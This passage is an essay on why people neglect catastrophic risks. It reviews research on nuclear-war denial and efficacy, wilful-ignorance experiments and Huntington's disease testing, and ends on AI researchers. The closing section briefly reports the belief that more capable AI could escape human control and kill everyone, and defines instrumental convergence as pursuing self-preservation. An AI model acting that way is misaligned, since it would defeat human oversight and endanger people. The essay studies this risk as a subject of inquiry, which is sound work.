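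The way people described nuclear war gives Lifton's theory some support. In the Pittsburgh survey, they talked more about ruined buildings than about injured people, and their descriptions contained about twice as much abstract as concrete content. Hiroshima survivors talked almost entirely about human suffering. But people who have never seen a disaster usually describe it vaguely, whether or not it frightens them. The theory is also hard to refute if signs of fear count as evidence of fear and calmness counts as evidence that people have buried it.

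### Not on their minds

Fiske offered a simpler explanation. Nuclear war had low salience for most people (it seldom came to mind), and they did not believe they could prevent it. She thought their lack of worry and their inaction were not irrational if they really could not prevent it. Some analysts doubted that even public opinion as a whole, let alone one person's letter, had much influence on foreign policy.

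Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, also compared nuclear war with other political issues. Most people pay little attention to politics and rarely do more than vote, if that. Fiske concluded that many of their reactions to nuclear war fitted this pattern, so the gap between their beliefs and their behaviour was not surprising. If the terror of annihilation were the main cause of inaction, people should have been noticeably less active on nuclear war than on less frightening issues. Far more was at stake in a nuclear war, but higher stakes give people a reason to act only if they think that acting would help.

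Fiske suspected that some of her colleagues saw suppressed terror in other people because they were worried themselves. Psychologists call this false consensus, the tendency to assume that others share one's own attitudes. Members of the American Psychological Association widely supported a 1982 resolution calling for an immediate halt to the arms race (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). That support is a reason to check psychologists' claims about hidden fear, but it doesn't show that the claims were wrong.

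### Why facts may not help

Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War?*, used decision theory to explain the same inaction. They attributed it to people's sense that individual action does not matter, and concluded that teaching people about the threat would do little unless it also made them feel that they could make a difference.

In a hypothetical example, a war would reduce a woman's well-being by 1,000 units, and an evening of campaigning would reduce it by 1 unit.

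| | A war is coming | No war is coming |
|---|---|---|
| She does nothing | −1,000 | 0 |
| She campaigns, which cuts her expected loss from war by a tenth | −901 | −1 |
| She campaigns, which changes nothing | −1,001 | −1 |

If campaigning cuts the loss by a tenth, she gains 99 units by campaigning when a war is coming and loses 1 when one isn't. She should campaign if she thinks the chance of war is above 1%. A lecture that raised her estimate from 0.5% to 5% would change her decision.

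If campaigning changes nothing, it leaves her 1 unit worse off whether or not a war is coming. The lecture is then useless to her as a guide to action, however accurate it is, just like the geologist's report on a slope that no wall could hold.

Fuld and Nevin add that people who think their actions make no difference to the outcome may also stop distinguishing real threats from false alarms. In the example, a woman whose campaigning works loses 99 units if she mistakes a real threat for a false alarm, so she has a reason to follow the news closely, while a woman whose campaigning does nothing loses nothing by confusing the two. Poor judgement about the danger could therefore result from low efficacy, even though a psychologist might see it as denial.

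As with voting, the argument is weaker for people who care about others. Suppose a woman values avoiding her own death at $5 million and a free evening at $20, and that an evening of campaigning reduces the chance of a war that would kill her by 1 in 10 million. The campaigning is worth only 50 cents to her if she counts nobody else. But if the war would also kill 100 million strangers, and she gives each of them 1% of the weight she gives herself, the campaigning is worth about $500,000.

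By this calculation, the small effect of campaigning is easily enough to excuse a purely selfish person. Someone who cares a little about strangers is excused only if she thinks the effect is almost exactly zero, or cannot tell whether campaigning would make war more or less likely. Many Americans could reasonably be unsure which it would do, because they thought a strong arsenal prevented war.

### Who took action

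If people act when they think it will help, those who acted should have had unusual beliefs about what they could achieve. In "The Threat of Nuclear War" (1983), Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists, who wrote to politicians or gave money to campaigns, with survivalists, who built shelters and stored food.

Fiske reports that activists and survivalists both tended to think war was fairly likely, though other studies did not always agree. The activists thought that citizens could prevent a war but that nobody could count on surviving one, while the survivalists thought they could survive a war that citizens could not prevent. Each group therefore took the kind of action it believed would work. Most other people expected neither to prevent the war nor to survive it, and they did nothing.

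This pattern is good evidence that efficacy matters, but it doesn't show that belief in efficacy came first. Someone might join a campaign because her friends belong to it and only later come to believe that campaigns work, and activists did report more support from family and friends than other people did. The survivalists felt that they had little control over their lives in general, so a specific belief about shelters and supplies distinguished them, rather than a confident personality.

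*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, describes an experiment that compared messages meant to increase people's sense of efficacy, frighten them or inform them. Frightening messages increased activism among women and decreased it among men. The dissertation's summary mentions no effect of the efficacy message, which does not support the view that a low sense of efficacy is the main obstacle to activism. But a short message may not persuade people that they can influence a superpower, so the experiment was not a strong test of what they would do if they believed they could.

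The same dissertation modelled how attitudes related to behaviour and found that both denial and a sense of power over political events directly affected people's intentions to act. This suggests that denial and a feeling of powerlessness each explain part of the inaction.

### The Day After

In November 1983, American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. The film spared viewers most of the effort of imagining a nuclear war. If that effort was all that had kept them from acting, many of them should have started to act.

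According to the studies that Fiske reviews, people thought about nuclear war more often after the film and became more pessimistic about shelters, food and medical care. Some contacted antinuclear groups, mostly for information. But the film did not prompt large numbers of letters to politicians or newspapers, and repeated studies found no change in the policies that people supported. Their sense of political efficacy did not change either. Within several weeks, they were thinking about nuclear war less often again.

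The film itself may not have caused the increase in attention, since people who did not watch it also reported thinking more about nuclear war. The surrounding news coverage apparently reached viewers and non-viewers alike. Because the increase was not limited to people who chose to watch, the result is more useful for judging the effect of publicity.

Fuld and Nevin's argument accounts for most of these results. People learned more about the danger from the publicity but got no new reason to think they could do anything about it, so they had little reason to keep thinking about it. Lifton could say that they had gone numb again. The two explanations differ more clearly in their predictions about who would watch the film. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that people with a greater sense of control over political events were more likely to watch. These people had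 more use for the information, as the value-of-information formula would suggest, but people who felt helpless may also have stayed away because they expected the film to upset them.

### The case for denial

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz replied to Fiske's chapter in the same volume, in *Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age* (1986). His best evidence for denial was that adolescents seemed more worried about nuclear war than adults. He thought it unlikely that people learn anything reassuring about the world as they grow up, so something else must reduce their worry, and he considered denial the best candidate. Young adults have a motive for denial, because they can hardly plan a career and a family while expecting the world to end.

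However, adults may also learn that they have less influence than they hoped, and work and children leave them less time to think about distant dangers. The comparison was between people of different ages, so researchers would have to follow the same people for years to show that their worry had declined. Fiske adds that adults may be less willing than adolescents to admit to worrying.

Breznitz also pointed out that people exaggerated the danger of nuclear power plants compared with that of dams. He wondered whether they were redirecting their fear of nuclear war toward something less terrible. This is possible, but people might fear radiation more than water for other reasons, and they can at least oppose a power plant planned for their town.

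Breznitz described denial as a series of defences. A person first denies that the danger concerns her, then that it is urgent, then that she is vulnerable. When the evidence makes all three denials untenable, she can still deny responsibility by saying that nothing she does would change anything. He believed that most of the world's enlightened citizens had reached this point. Fiske considered this sense of powerlessness a reasonable judgement about politics, but Breznitz thought it was a defence against an uncomfortable duty.

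Both could be right about different people. Someone may say that she cannot prevent a war because she has thought it through, because everyone else says so, or because she would otherwise have to give up her evenings to campaigning. Seeing how people respond to good evidence that a campaign is working would help to distinguish these motives. For other dangers, offering a more effective precaution would provide a similar test.

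Breznitz acknowledged that parts of his account were speculative and that it was difficult to separate denial from a lack of concern. He even gave a reason for neglect that requires no denial: people have other things on their minds, such as interest rates and their diets.

Other psychologists found that people reported intense fear and sadness when asked about nuclear war, and took this as evidence that they normally lived by a kind of make-believe. But people who rarely think about nuclear war will still find it frightening when a researcher asks about it. They would also report fear and sadness if asked about the death of a child, even if they had not been suppressing the thought.

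### What the questionnaires could measure

*The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 67 women and 49 men, looked at how people coped with the threat. People who distanced themselves from it reported less distress, whereas people who tried to escape or avoid it reported more. The researcher had expected avoidance to go with less distress. The link between avoidance and greater distress suggests that some people were struggling with unpleasant thoughts, which low salience alone would not explain.

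The same study found more distress among people who believed that citizens could help prevent a war. This could be because people attend to a danger when they can do something about it, or because people who feel helpless protect themselves by not feeling anything. The sample was small and unusually well educated, and the correlations cannot show whether distress leads to avoidance or the other way round.

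A more basic problem with the scales researchers used to measure denial and numbing is that a view counted as denial can have another cause. Kause and colleagues, including Fiske, describe one scale that measured denial through overly optimistic views of people's ability to deal with nuclear weapons. Someone could hold such a view because it is comforting or because they trust deterrence, the theory that neither side will attack because the other would retaliate.

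Another study measured numbing by asking people whether they considered nuclear war a critical issue, tried to learn about it, and discussed or blocked their feelings about it. A busy person with no buried fear would probably say that she did not try to learn about nuclear war and seldom discussed it. Only the question about blocking feelings comes close to distinguishing her from someone in denial, and even that question relies on people noticing and reporting something that, according to the theory, they are trying not to notice.

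So a high score on these scales is weak evidence of denial, and people with low scores may still be in denial. This is also a reason for some caution about the Connecticut finding that denial affected intentions.

Getting people to act would not have settled the dispute either, because both sides recommended similar remedies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986) accepted that frightening tactics had numbed many people and urged activists to use anger, love, hope and action instead. Fiske, who doubted that most people were numb, also advised activists to combine frightening messages with something people could do.

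### The quiet years after 1963

Changes in public concern over time provide another test. Boyer describes how Americans worried intensely about nuclear weapons in the late 1950s and early 1960s, then largely stopped. In 1959, 64% named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. The turning point was the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. Hundreds of delegates had attended the Student Peace Union's earlier conventions, but only 25 came in spring 1964, and the group disbanded.

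Boyer argues that psychic numbing cannot fully explain why people were active at one time and passive at another. They had as much reason to numb themselves in 1960 as in 1970, and if they could always do so, something else must explain the change. A constant tendency to numb themselves could still explain why most people did nothing even in the active years.

Low efficacy doesn't explain the timing well either. The campaigners against nuclear tests had just won much of what they wanted. If a sense of efficacy were enough to sustain activism, this success should have encouraged them to ask for more.

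A change in the threat explains more of the decline in fear. Fallout had endangered people's own families, with radioactive strontium turning up in wheat and milk, and the treaty largely removed that danger. Relations with the Soviet Union also improved. Boyer therefore thinks the decline had "a certain rational basis". But the arsenals kept growing, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. The tests were now underground, where hardly anyone noticed them.

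Several of Boyer's other explanations imply that paying attention had come to take more effort. A citizen who wanted to follow nuclear policy had to learn a long list of acronyms and theories that a small group of experts debated partly in secret. The treaties also gave her an easy reason to assume that things were improving. Someone who relied on headlines could reasonably conclude that the danger had passed, even if she had no wish to deceive herself.

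The Vietnam War then competed for the attention that remained. In a 1969 poll that asked for the two or three most important problems facing the nation, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war. The question measured priorities rather than fear, so the other 98% didn't necessarily feel safe. But Vietnam can't explain the start of the decline, because the major escalation came in February 1965, when the movement had already shrunk.

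Low efficacy may help to explain why people cared more about other problems. Student radicals who went to organise in poor neighbourhoods in 1963 and 1964 found that residents ranked the arms race well below rubbish collection. Neighbours can press the city to collect rubbish and can see whether it does.

### The freeze campaign

Public interest revived around 1980. Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Campaigners collected signatures for this "freeze" and put it on ballots in several states in 1982.

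The nuclear freeze proposal made it easier to form an opinion. Voters did not have to compare missile systems or understand a treaty, and those already at the polling station could support the freeze in a few seconds. A single vote was still no more likely to decide the result, so Downs's argument that voters have little reason to become informed still applied. Supporters may have been expressing a view rather than expecting to change policy.

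The 77% support that Fiske reports was unusually broad, varying little by sex, age, income or education. She also cites evidence that support for such a policy had held firm since 1945, so the campaign seems to have given people an easy way to express an opinion they already had. Yet most of them only voiced support. Fiske's evidence on this comes largely from studies published between 1983 and 1985, during the campaign or soon afterwards, when people could easily find ways to help.

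Many people did the easy thing and few did the harder things, as we would expect if the effort and the small chance of making a difference held them back. This is only weak evidence against denial, because a person can tick a box against nuclear war without dwelling on it, and doing so may even relieve her of the feeling that she ought to do more.

The threat had also changed again. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, relations between the superpowers deteriorated, and both sides deployed new missiles. Citizens who followed the news had good reason to worry more even without a freeze proposal, so it is hard to say how much of the revival came from having a simple demand to support.

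However, the surveys do not clearly show that people thought war was more likely than before. In 1954, the average American put the chance of another world war at about 50–50, somewhat higher than people did in the early 1980s, and expected it to be nuclear. If these answers are comparable, people's activism cannot have depended only on how likely they thought war was. Their belief that they could survive had changed more. Once people give up on shelters and military protection, preventing the war is the only useful thing left to do, and this may have made the freeze more attractive.

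### Research after the Cold War

Researchers' interest later followed a similar course. Kause and colleagues searched for studies of people's responses to nuclear weapons published between 1987 and January 2024 and found 256 articles. Most appeared around the end of the Cold War or after 2020. Of the 483 authors, 84% had published only one of these articles. Research on emotions and climate change produced about five times as many articles in just 15 years.

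Kause and colleagues suggest that disarmament made nuclear war seem less urgent, and that nuclear weapons may have been less salient to younger psychologists. These reasons could explain why psychologists studied other subjects in the 1990s, even if they weren't numb with fear. About 12,300 nuclear weapons still existed in 2025.

Newer research has not settled the argument between Lifton and Fiske. Only 57 of the articles used samples representative of the general population, and only nine examined activists. Many of the more recent ones examine when people would approve of using nuclear weapons rather than why they ignore the danger. Only four studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers publicly committed to a plan in advance. Kause and colleagues recommend supplementing questionnaires with preregistered experiments and observations of real behaviour, since people's answers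 about themselves can be inaccurate and usually have no consequences for them.

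## Experiments that separate inattention from avoidance

Laboratory experiments avoid some of the problems with questionnaires, because researchers can offer people free information, watch whether they take it, and change one motive at a time. Many of these experiments copy one that Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published in 2007. A participant chose between two options that paid her and an anonymous stranger. She always got $6 from option A and $5 from option B, but what the stranger got depended on which of two equally likely versions of the game they were playing.

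| | Interests conflict | Interests coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for her, $1 for the stranger | $6 for her, $5 for the stranger |
| Option B | $5 for her, $5 for the stranger | $5 for her, $1 for the stranger |

The participant knew about both versions and could click a button to find out which one applied. According to *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of the experiments that followed, 44% chose without clicking. Their ignorance was associated with selfishness. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), 74% of people chose the even split when they could see the conflict from the start, but only 37% did when they had to click to see it.

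The usual explanation is that ignorance serves as an excuse. Someone who takes the $6 without looking can tell herself that she may have done no harm. This is motivated avoidance, but its purpose is to keep an excuse rather than to avoid distressing news.

Rational ignorance can explain part of the result. Someone who would take the $6 regardless of the effect on the stranger has no use for the information, because it cannot change her decision. When people could see the conflict without clicking, 26% took the $6. If those who had to click were equally selfish, rational ignorance could account for up to 26 of the 44 percentage points. The remaining 18 seem to reflect people's desire for an excuse.

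Larson and Capra tested whether people stayed ignorant only to avoid the effort of clicking. They gave students at Emory University two folders, only one of which revealed the stranger's payments. Opening either folder took the same time and effort, yet 53% opened the one that kept them ignorant. The study had only 54 students, half of whom made no choices, so the percentage is imprecise. Looking may also require more effort after the folder is open, since a participant may then have to weigh a dollar for herself against four for a stranger.

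### Taking away the excuse

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the excuse explanation with a control condition in which people had no selfish choice to excuse. The money that would have gone to the person choosing went to a second stranger instead, so the chooser gained nothing from either option. A chooser who wanted to feel fair could click and then pick the fair option without losing money. Anyone who still didn't click must have had a reason other than excusing a selfish choice.

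Their reasoning fits into a simple model. Let *m* be the benefit that a person gets from the information, leaving aside her self-image. Let *k* be the cost of looking, and μ the value to her self-image of not knowing. In the original game, she stays ignorant if

m < k + μ

In the control condition μ is zero, so she stays ignorant only if m < k. If F(x) is the share of people whose m is below x, the share who stay ignorant for the sake of their self-image is F(k + μ) − F(k), which is the ignorance rate in the original game minus the rate in the control condition.

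In the first of six studies, 67% of participants stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, compared with 54% when only strangers' money was. The difference is 13 percentage points, so self-image explains 13 of every 67 cases of ignorance, or 19%. The other 81% must have another cause. The six studies and their variations had 6,421 participants.

| Study | Participants | Highest payment to the chooser | Ignorant, own money at stake | Ignorant, only strangers' money at stake | Share of ignorance due to self-image |
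|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online | $0.60 | 67% | 54% | 19% |
| 2 | Online | $0.60 | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| 3 | Online | $0.60 | 65% | 51% | 22% |
| 4 | Students | $6 | 62% | 41% | 34% |
| 5 | Online | $0.60 | 65% | 56% | 14% |
| 6 | Online | $6 | 73% | 52% | 29% |

The difference was statistically clear in every study except the fifth, where it was marginal. Exley and Kessler warn against relying on the exact percentages, which vary even between repetitions of the same experiment. They are more confident that self-image matters and that it matters less than earlier work suggested.

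Earlier researchers often compared the share of people who stayed ignorant with the share who were selfish when informed, as in the calculation above that left 18 points unexplained. In Exley and Kessler's first study, this method would attribute 34 points (67 minus 33) to self-image instead of 13. With this method, generous people who skipped the button in a hurry are counted as looking for an excuse. The method also misses any selfish people who avoided the information to feel better about a choice they would have made anyway. The first error was evidently larger in these studies.

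### Missing out on their own money

Perhaps people paid less attention in the control condition because none of the money was theirs. In their fifth study, Exley and Kessler therefore added a condition in which the person choosing received both payments. If people pay more attention when more of their own money is at stake, this condition biases the estimate in the opposite direction from the first control, so the true effect of self-image should lie between the two estimates. The estimates were almost the same, at 14% and 15%.

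The new condition also measures inattention when looking would earn participants more money. A participant who chose A without looking received either 70 cents or $1.10, an average of 90 cents. One who looked first could choose the better option, which paid $1.00 in one version and $1.10 in the other, an average of $1.05. Clicking to look was therefore worth 15 cents on average, yet 55% of participants did not click.

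Saving effort seems unlikely to justify this. Even if looking took half a minute, earning 15 cents for it works out to $18 an hour, and people who valued their time much more highly would probably not have been doing online studies for small sums. The choices of those who didn't look also suggest confusion. If everyone who looked then took the larger amount, the rest must have split about evenly between A and B, although A paid 10 cents more on average. They may have picked a button arbitrarily. Like the online workers who undervalued reminders, many of these participants seem to have managed their attention badly by their own standards.

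Exley and Kessler tested what else kept people from looking. In one variation, they paid the first player 50 cents whichever option the participant chose, so nobody had to favour one person over another and neither version of the game was worse than the other. With only strangers' money at stake, ignorance fell from 54% to 44% in the two studies combined. Some people had apparently been avoiding an awkward trade-off between two strangers, or avoiding finding out that they were in the worse version.

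Changing the screen made a bigger difference. In the standard game, a participant sees buttons to choose A, choose B, or reveal the payments, so someone who presses one at random stays ignorant two thirds of the time. Exley and Kessler had some participants first decide whether to see the payments, and then choose A or B. This made the question easier to understand, and skipping the information no longer let people finish sooner.

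In the third study, 65% of participants stayed ignorant in the original game. The rate fell to 51% without the selfish motive, 45% when there was also no conflict between the players, and 20% when participants also had to answer the question about information first. The last change reduced ignorance more than the first two combined, and it cannot have worked by removing an excuse for selfishness, because participants no longer had a selfish motive.

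When Exley and Kessler told participants what each option paid, and helping the stranger cost them nothing, more than 90% chose the option that helped. People can therefore care about what happens to someone else and still not press a button to find out. Likewise, someone in the earlier cases who says she cares about a danger but has never read about it may be sincere.

### How much ignorance is wilful

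*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could choose whether to get the information than when they received it automatically.

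In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and Margarita Leib explain that the data came from 22 studies. On average, 55% of people made the altruistic choice when they knew the consequences, but only 39% did when they could avoid knowing. If the whole drop came from the 40 in every 100 people who stayed ignorant, about 16 of those 40 would have been generous had they known the consequences. This is a large effect on behaviour, but it doesn't show why they stayed ignorant, because a participant who overlooked the button could also have taken the selfish option.

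Vu and Leib also tried to find out why people stay ignorant. People who chose to get the information were 7 percentage points more likely to act altruistically than people who received it without asking. They argue that this difference would not exist if confusion, laziness or indifference were the only causes of ignorance, and conclude that people stay ignorant at least partly to protect their self-image. They don't estimate how much of the ignorance this motive explains, and they accept that some participants may have overlooked the button.

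The 7-point difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because indifference alone could produce it. A person who intends to take the larger payment regardless has no reason to click. If many such people don't click, those who do will be more generous than average, even if nobody wants an excuse. Careful people may also be more likely both to click and to share. Exley and Kessler's comparison doesn't have this problem, because they removed the motive to seek an excuse and randomly assigned people to the two conditions.

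Grossman and Hua obtained ignorance rates for 14 of the published studies in the meta-analysis. The median was 44%, the same as in the original experiment, but the rates ranged from 16% to 73%. Some later experiments, including one in Norway and one on donations, found no comparable effect. Small changes in wording have also altered the results, so 40% is not a general measure of how often people choose not to know.

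### When ignorance takes effort

One way to separate avoidance from inattention is to vary whether people must act to get information or to avoid it. Zachary Grossman did this in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014). When people had to click to become informed, 45% stayed ignorant. When they had to click either way, 25% chose ignorance. When the information would appear unless they clicked to stop it, only 3% chose ignorance.

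Hardly anyone clicked to stop the information, but this does not prove that hardly anyone wanted to avoid it. A person who deliberately asks not to know has a poorer excuse than one who never asked for the information, so some people who wanted an excuse may have given up when they had to seek ignorance openly. Dread should work differently, because a person who finds the news itself frightening still benefits from avoiding it, even if everyone can see that she did so on purpose.

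Other experiments have varied the price of the information. Grossman and Hua report that people look more often when looking is cheaper, as one would expect if they were saving effort or money. But some people have stayed ignorant even when it cost them money, which looks more like avoidance. Exley and Kessler ask whether some of them were paying to spare themselves the effort of thinking about the decision. If so, even paying to stay ignorant would not prove that a person wanted an excuse.

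Time pressure also makes ignorance more common. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment by Grossman and colleagues in which asking about information and payments on separate screens substantially reduced ignorance, but an earlier comparison by Grossman had found almost no difference. Grossman and Hua conclude that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance, though researchers don't yet know when each matters.

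Grossman and Hua point to a later study by Exley and Kessler, "Motivated Errors" (2024), which found that people make self-serving mistakes in a wide range of confusing situations. The earlier subtraction should still count such mistakes as motivated if people make them only when their own money is at stake. But outside the laboratory, almost every question about a large danger is confusing, so people who want to misunderstand have many more opportunities.

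### A test that few people take

Unlike the participants in these games, people at risk of Huntington's disease face frightening news about themselves. Their behaviour is the strongest evidence in this literature that the desire to avoid information can outweigh its usefulness.

Huntington's disease gradually destroys control of movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually start between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene for it, and a blood test introduced in 1993 shows for certain whether they do. When *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) appeared, there was no cure, though at least one drug could ease the movement symptoms.

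The researchers followed 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test. Over about ten years, around 7% took it, and only about 5% did so before showing any signs of the disease. The researchers had chosen people who were untested at the start, but studies of other groups found similarly low rates.

The information would have been useful even without a cure. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as people who knew they did not, after adjusting for age, sex and education. They were also more likely to make major changes to their finances and their leisure. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2012), by the same researchers, found that people whose life expectancy was shortened by the disease completed less education and job training.

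The test itself is cheap. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and visits to a neurologist and a counsellor might double the total. When Oster and colleagues asked people why they hadn't taken the test, only 20% cited the financial cost as an important reason and only 8% cited the time it took, while 60% said they preferred living with uncertainty.

Fear of losing insurance could also deter people in the United States from being tested, and many paid for the test themselves, probably to keep the result private. This should have been less of a problem in Canada, which has national health care. But testing before symptoms was only slightly more common there, at about 7% compared with 5%.

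### Why a useful result can be unwelcome

Suppose that planning for the wrong future, whether good health or the disease, would cost a woman the equivalent of $100,000. Without the test, she has a 50% chance of being wrong. The test removes that chance, so its practical value is $50,000, compared with a price of perhaps $600. Even if the wrong plan cost her only $2,000, the test would be worth $1,000, so a purely practical person should nearly always take it.

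Oster and colleagues explain the refusals with a model of "optimal expectations" based on work by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker. In this model, people enjoy looking forward to a good future, and those who remain uncertain can believe that they are healthier than the evidence suggests. They must then act on that belief, and they may be worse off later if it is wrong. Once they take the test, they can no longer choose what to believe.

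Let *p* be the chance that the woman carries the gene. Let Ω be her loss if she plans for good health and turns out to be a carrier, and δ the pleasure she would lose if she stopped expecting good health. The test costs C. As long as she would otherwise assume that she is healthy, the value of the test to her is

p(Ω − δ) − C

If she doesn't carry the gene, the test doesn't change her plans or hopes, because she was already assuming good health. If she does carry it, she gains Ω by planning correctly and loses δ by learning the truth. If δ is larger than Ω, she should refuse the test even if it is free.

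If the expectation of good health is worth $90,000 to her, then at a 50% risk the test is worth only $5,000 before subtracting its price, a tenth of its practical value. The two theories also make opposite predictions about what happens as signs of the disease appear and her risk rises.

| Chance that she carries the gene | Practical value of the test | Value when her beliefs also matter |
|---|---|---|
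| 50% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 70% | $30,000 | $7,000 |

In the practical model, she switches to planning for the disease once her risk exceeds 50%. As the risk rises further, she becomes surer of this plan and has less to learn from the test. In the other model, she keeps planning for good health, so the expected harm from that plan grows and the test becomes more worthwhile. Oster and colleagues found that people were more likely to take the test as signs of the disease increased, as the second model predicts.

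People's beliefs also fit the second model. Even people with signs that a clinician considered unmistakable put their own chance of carrying the gene at 52% on average, and 11% of them said they had no chance of carrying it. Untested people, including those whose true risk was above 90%, made most of the major decisions in the study as if they were certain they didn't have the gene.

The practical model could still explain people's behaviour if planning for an illness that never comes were far worse than failing to plan for one that does. At a 90% risk, the first mistake would have to be at least nine times as bad as the second. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire, or have children, too early or too late. Respondents were fairly evenly divided on both questions, which does not support such a large difference, although these respondents were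 not at risk of the disease themselves.

Perhaps the most telling result is that many people took the test when they already knew from their symptoms that they were ill (30% in the main study and 75% in another). They had little left to learn from it, and it cost the same as before. They could use the result as proof when claiming disability benefits, but so could anyone who tested positive before having symptoms. Unlike people without symptoms, though, they no longer had any hope of being healthy that a positive result could take away.

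Some of the optimism may have been unintentional, because the clinicians did not tell participants what they had observed, people can miss early signs in themselves, and the disease affects thinking. But Oster and colleagues adjusted for unnoticed signs when they calculated people's true risk, and found the same optimism among those whose symptoms were too mild to have impaired their judgement much. Procrastination is not a full explanation either, because people who just kept putting off the test would not have had such optimistic beliefs.

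Refusing the test is motivated avoidance, while assuming that one is healthy despite clear symptoms comes close to denial. Oster and colleagues still think refusal serves people's own interests, because people can value a decade of hope more than the ability to plan those years well.

### From experiments to catastrophes

The games involved very small sums, but larger stakes did not make people noticeably more attentive. In Exley and Kessler's sixth study, payments were ten times as high as in the other online studies, and 52% of people still stayed ignorant when they had nothing to excuse. The two studies with $6 at stake also produced the highest estimates of the role of self-image, so an excuse may become more attractive when there is more to gain. But in *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, an experiment on climate change, avoidance seemed to make people more selfish mainly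 when the difference in payments was small, perhaps because people will take a large gain even when they know about the harm.

Students in the ball-counting experiments responded weakly to higher rewards, but how people behave with six dollars at stake is a poor guide to how they respond to a danger that could kill them. Nobody has tested what the students would do if their lives were at risk.

The information in the games was also much easier to get and use than information about catastrophic risks. One click showed participants with certainty which option was better for the stranger. Someone who wants to understand the risk of a pandemic or a nuclear war has to read for hours and decide which experts to trust, and may still not know what to do. If half of participants overlook one useful click, many more people are likely to overlook a difficult subject. Inattention should therefore explain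 at least as much ignorance outside the laboratory as inside it, although people also have better excuses for not learning about difficult subjects.

Guilt is another reason for caution in applying Dana, Weber and Kuang's game to catastrophic risks. In the game, ignorance gives an excuse to someone who profits by harming another person. Most people threatened by a flood or a war are potential victims and earn nothing from the danger. The game is closer to the position of a company such as TEPCO, which could avoid paying for new defences by leaving a tsunami warning unexamined. It is less relevant to a citizen who has never read about reactors, although she too may avoid learning about a danger if knowing would oblige her to spend her evenings campaigning.

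The Huntington's study is about dread, so it is a closer match for people who fear dying in a catastrophe. It gives some support to the idea behind psychic numbing, that people can put a terrible prospect aside to live normally. But its participants faced a 50% risk of a particular illness, and most would have had a parent with it. Few people in rich countries have seen anything comparable to a nuclear war or a global catastrophe, so the thought of one probably frightens them less.

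There is also no test that can show whether a catastrophe is coming, as a blood test can for some diseases. However much a person reads, she will find experts who disagree, and she can go on believing the more hopeful ones. Oster and colleagues suggest that a less accurate test might be more attractive because it would leave people some freedom to believe what they liked. For the same reason, reading about an uncertain danger should be less frightening than taking a definitive test, though it is also less useful.

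Knowing about a risk also has a different practical value when everyone shares the risk. A woman who learns that she has the Huntington's gene can retire early or change her savings without anyone else's help. Similar plans would be useful to someone who expected a global disaster in 15 years, but she would need other people to act too if she wanted to prevent it. Her chance of being affected by most catastrophes in the near future is also far below 50%.

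At low probabilities, dread and effort can together keep someone ignorant when neither would alone. Suppose the woman in the example faces a 1% chance of a disaster, with the same $100,000 loss from planning badly and the same $90,000 pleasure from expecting a good future. Finding out for certain whether it was coming would be worth $1,000 to her for planning, but only $100 after allowing for dread. Suppose also that finding out takes a day that she values at $200. She would spend the day if she cared only about planning, and she would want even unpleasant news if getting it took no effort. She stays ignorant because finding out is both unpleasant and tiring, so if she were asked which is the real reason, there would be no correct answer.

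## AI researchers and investors, who are paid to be informed

The woman in the last example stayed ignorant partly because finding out would have taken her a day. Some people can do that kind of research as part of their jobs. Many AI researchers and executives think AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Other AI researchers already understand much of the technology involved, and investors pay analysts to study it for them.

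AI researchers and investors are paid to be informed, so their attention costs are low. If these costs were the main cause of neglect, neither group should show much of it. Any neglect they do show needs another explanation. They may gain nothing from knowing about the danger, think they can do nothing about it, disagree with the arguments after considering them, or prefer not to know.

### What researchers know about AI safety

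*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. The survey was emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% specialised in AI safety. Respondents rated their knowledge of several concepts from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

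| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to keep control of AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% |
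| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Markov random fields | A type of statistical model used in machine learning | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data | 43% |

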